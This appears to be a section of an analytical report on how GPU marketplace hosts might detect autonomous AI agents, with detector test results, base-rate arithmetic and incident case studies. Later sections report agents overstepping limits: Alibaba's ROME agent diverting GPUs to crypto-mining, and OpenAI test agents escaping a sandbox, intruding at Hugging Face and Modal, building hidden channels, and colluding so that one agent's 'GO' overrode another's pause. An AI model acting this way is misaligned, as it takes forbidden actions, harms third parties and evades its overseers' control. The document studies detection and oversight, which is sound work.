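Agent Detector uses a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services to identify programs and the services they connect to. If a program connects to a listed AI service and has a shell beneath it in the process tree, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for other evidence, such as model servers running on the machine, but doesn't read prompts.

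| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Exact twins flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule, scripting programs only | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows each detector's majority result across five runs. Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights, which are closer to a host's root access, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and still flagged nothing harmless.

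Agent Detector's perfect score partly reflects how Canale and Soulis counted. The tool also flagged all three AI components, which they report separately. It got credit for two of the agents only because they contacted a model service, and it flagged the component without tools on the same evidence. Canale and Soulis call this way of counting generous. If only "probable agent" reports count, the tool found 10 of the 12 agents and flagged none of the components. The remote service's identity mainly shows that a program uses AI, while the shell suggests that the program is an agent.

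The researchers also used the test results to correct Agent Detector. An early version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and a later one missed all four agents whose model services sat behind shared content-delivery networks. The researchers fixed both faults and reran the same tests, so the results on those cases don't show how well the program handles new ones.

The timing also favoured detection, because each scan came within seconds of an agent starting. When the researchers ran 40 scans at random moments on an agent that worked in short bursts, Agent Detector caught it in 15. The tool can recognise a service behind a shared network only while Windows has the name lookup cached, which was less than five minutes in their tests. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an unlisted relay, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

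A marketplace host running Linux could avoid some of these problems by recording events as they happen instead of scanning once an hour. Canale and Soulis think their approach would carry over to Linux, but they tested it only on one Windows workstation.

Their harmless workloads also did not include a training job, a web crawler or a public chatbot, which a GPU host would need to tell apart from agents. Even for workloads similar to those tested, zero false alarms in nine is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as a third.

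### Two identical agents, one with an owner

A host can tell an agent from its behavioural twin by the identity of the services each connects to, but this doesn't show whether the agent is autonomous. Suppose two tenants each rent a machine and start OpenClaw with the same image, model service and instructions, and each gets a daily report from their agent. One tenant reads the reports and would stop the agent if something went wrong. The other loses interest after a month and never looks again, but nothing on the rented machine changes as a result.

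In Canale and Soulis's notation, both parts now match:

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) = ι(b)

The two agents differ only in a fact about a person somewhere else, so x(a) = x(b). Any detector that relies on what it can observe on the machine must therefore return the same result for both. Canale and Soulis don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the same reasoning.

A machine whose agent has an attentive owner looks the same to a host as one whose agent has nobody in charge, until the owner steps in. An owner who corrects the agent sends a message into the container, so a host can sometimes find good evidence that someone is in charge. Evidence that nobody is in charge is much harder to find, because a satisfied owner may also leave no traces.

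The host also has to decide what counts as directing an agent. Someone who approves every purchase clearly directs it, and someone who has forgotten it exists clearly doesn't. A tenant who set a goal in June, pays the bill every month and never reads the results is somewhere in between. More data from the machine wouldn't settle whether that tenant is directing the agent.

### Possible signs and their lawful doubles

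Some signs may still be more common when nobody is in charge of an agent. The most direct is its stored instructions, which might be to keep itself running, earn money and rent another machine before the lease ends. But a developer can write the same instructions for an experiment, publish the agent under their own name and watch it closely, and its files would look much like those of an agent that no one answers for.

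A wallet in the container is another possible sign. On Akash, the host knows which address pays for the lease. If the container holds the key to that address, the software there can add to its own deposit or rent a machine elsewhere. An agent with no owner would need something like this, but a company might do the same to keep its service from stopping over a holiday. Trading bots also hold keys and move money at all hours, usually for an owner who collects the profits. Searching for the key is also highly intrusive, since a host who finds it can spend the tenant's money.

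The absence of human logins is weaker evidence. A host can see when someone opens a remote session on a container, but many tenants never need one because their program starts by itself and delivers its results through a web page. An owner can also direct an agent through a messaging app, and those instructions arrive as ordinary encrypted traffic. Logins don't prove a person is present either, because an agent on another machine can log in with a stored key and type commands.

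Finding several of these signs together strengthens a host's case, but by less than it might seem, because harmless programs can show several of them too. An unattended trading bot has a wallet and no logins, and a self-funding agent with a named developer can have all three signs.

Evidence from outside the machine may be better. A marketplace may have verified the tenant's identity, or the host could ask the tenant what the program is for. A sensible reply used to suggest that a person had written it, but a language model can now write one.

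Canale and Soulis mention proposals for agents to carry identifiers, or signed proof that a user has authorized them to act. Such proof could show who is responsible for an agent, but only if the agent cooperates. As long as ordinary tenants' agents don't carry identifiers, a host can infer very little from a missing one.

### The base rate

A detector that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. If a detector for autonomous agents had the same rates, and one lease in 10,000 ran an agent, it would raise about 310 false alarms for every agent it caught.

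These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The rates are for recognising training, not autonomy, and the one in 10,000 is simply an assumption.

Among 10,000 leases, the detector would on average produce:

correct alarms = 1 × 0.989 = 0.989

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

share of alarms that are correct = 0.989 / (0.989 + 306) ≈ 0.0032

About one alarm in 310 would be true. A host with 200 leases a year would get about six false alarms annually and could expect an autonomous agent once every 50 years.

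Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching more of the agents. Even if the detector never missed one, only about one alarm in 307 would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless lease in 10,000, roughly 300 times fewer than in the example. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector was that good would require testing it on about 30,000 harmless leases without a single false alarm.

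In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds that a lease runs an autonomous agent by 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. If a second test had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first's, alarms from both would multiply the odds by about 1,045, and one double alarm in 11 would be true. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a trading bot that triggers a false alarm on one test may well trigger one on the other.

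False alarms also put tenants' privacy at risk. If the host followed up every alarm by reading the tenant's prompts, it would read the private data of about 306 harmless tenants for each autonomous agent it found. Many hosts have promised not to read such data.

The detector's flags are more likely to be correct when a host starts from a complaint or security alert instead of scanning everyone. If the alert narrows the search to a group in which one lease in 100 runs an autonomous agent, about one in four of the same detector's flags would be correct. Alibaba and Hugging Face both discovered agents by investigating signs of trouble, without looking for AI.

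### Alibaba's ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes an incident during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent attempts tasks, receives scores and gradually changes in response. The agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first treated this as a conventional security problem, such as a misconfigured network or a break-in from outside.

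The alerts recurred at irregular times in several training runs. The developers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining, and its logs showed that it had started these actions itself, although they were not part of any task.

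A marketplace host could have received the same kind of firewall alert and used root access to trace the traffic to a process. But the developers found the cause by comparing the alerts with the agent's own records. Because they ran the agent, they knew where those records were and what it was supposed to be doing. A host who saw mining traffic would naturally conclude that the tenant was mining, and a tenant unaware of the agent's activity might honestly deny it.

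In this incident, the developers had set the agent's tasks and could stop it, so they were directing it in the ordinary sense, but nobody had directed the mining. An agent may therefore have an accountable owner and still take actions the owner doesn't know about.

### OpenAI's agents at Modal and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their closed environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reported that the agents had also used a container at Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' programs on its machines. Of the companies involved, Modal was in the position most like a marketplace host's.

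The companies noticed different parts of the incident at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | OpenAI | An internal software service failing under the agents' activity |
| In the days before 16 July | Hugging Face | A set of security signals that together suggested a break-in |
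| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual use of credentials |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled the July failure didn't know how significant the message board was. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The agents found another way to communicate by 8 July, and one of them reached the container at Modal the next day.

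Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts and link related ones. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, correctly described the intruder as an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company could not identify which model the system used or who was running it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this the victim's view. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

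OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk by OpenAI. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company whether OpenAI was also a victim. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same agents. A marketplace host would know far less about a tenant's agent than OpenAI knew about its own.

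At Modal, the agent ran inside an ordinary customer's container. Modal says the customer's application was open to the internet without a login and was designed to run code that anyone submitted. It also says that its own platform remained secure and that no other customers' programs were affected. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave a similar account in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Nothing in Modal's statement indicates that the company noticed the agent at the time.

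Inspecting the customer's account might well have turned up nothing wrong. The customer was real, and the application was meant to run strangers' code. The start command, image and payment details would all have correctly pointed to an accountable tenant. But the agent was an uninvited user of the tenant's program, so even a host who knew who had rented the machine would not have known who was using it.

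### What an agent's own text adds

Telemetry can show that a GPU paused while a command ran. An agent's prompts, saved conversations and memory files (the notes it keeps for later sessions) can show what the command was for, who asked for it and whether the agent had permission.

Text of this kind helped investigators in the Hugging Face case. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from 9 to 13 July, partly from logs that the agents had left on the machine they used as a base. That machine was a container on a third party's platform.

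Hugging Face had language models analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the systems couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. A marketplace host who sent a suspicious tenant's records to a commercial model could meet the same refusals.

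A detailed record can also change how investigators interpret an intrusion. Hugging Face initially described an attacker and reported the incident to law enforcement, but the agents were looking for answers to their test. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical review, later concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do.

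The agents' reasoning, part of which OpenAI has published, reveals even more. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Anyone who read that line would learn that the writer was an agent with an assigned task, that it was working with others, and that it had left the task behind, none of which packet sizes or power readings could have shown.

However, someone has to read the text in time. OpenAI could review its agents' reasoning afterwards, but the July alarms came from a failing service and misused credentials.

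Text is less reliable evidence of who is in charge. A file may name an owner who left months ago or contain instructions that the tenant copied from someone else's agent. A message where a user normally writes may come from another program, and so may a clear approval. In the OpenAI case, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. A host who found that message in a container could easily have taken it for a human order.
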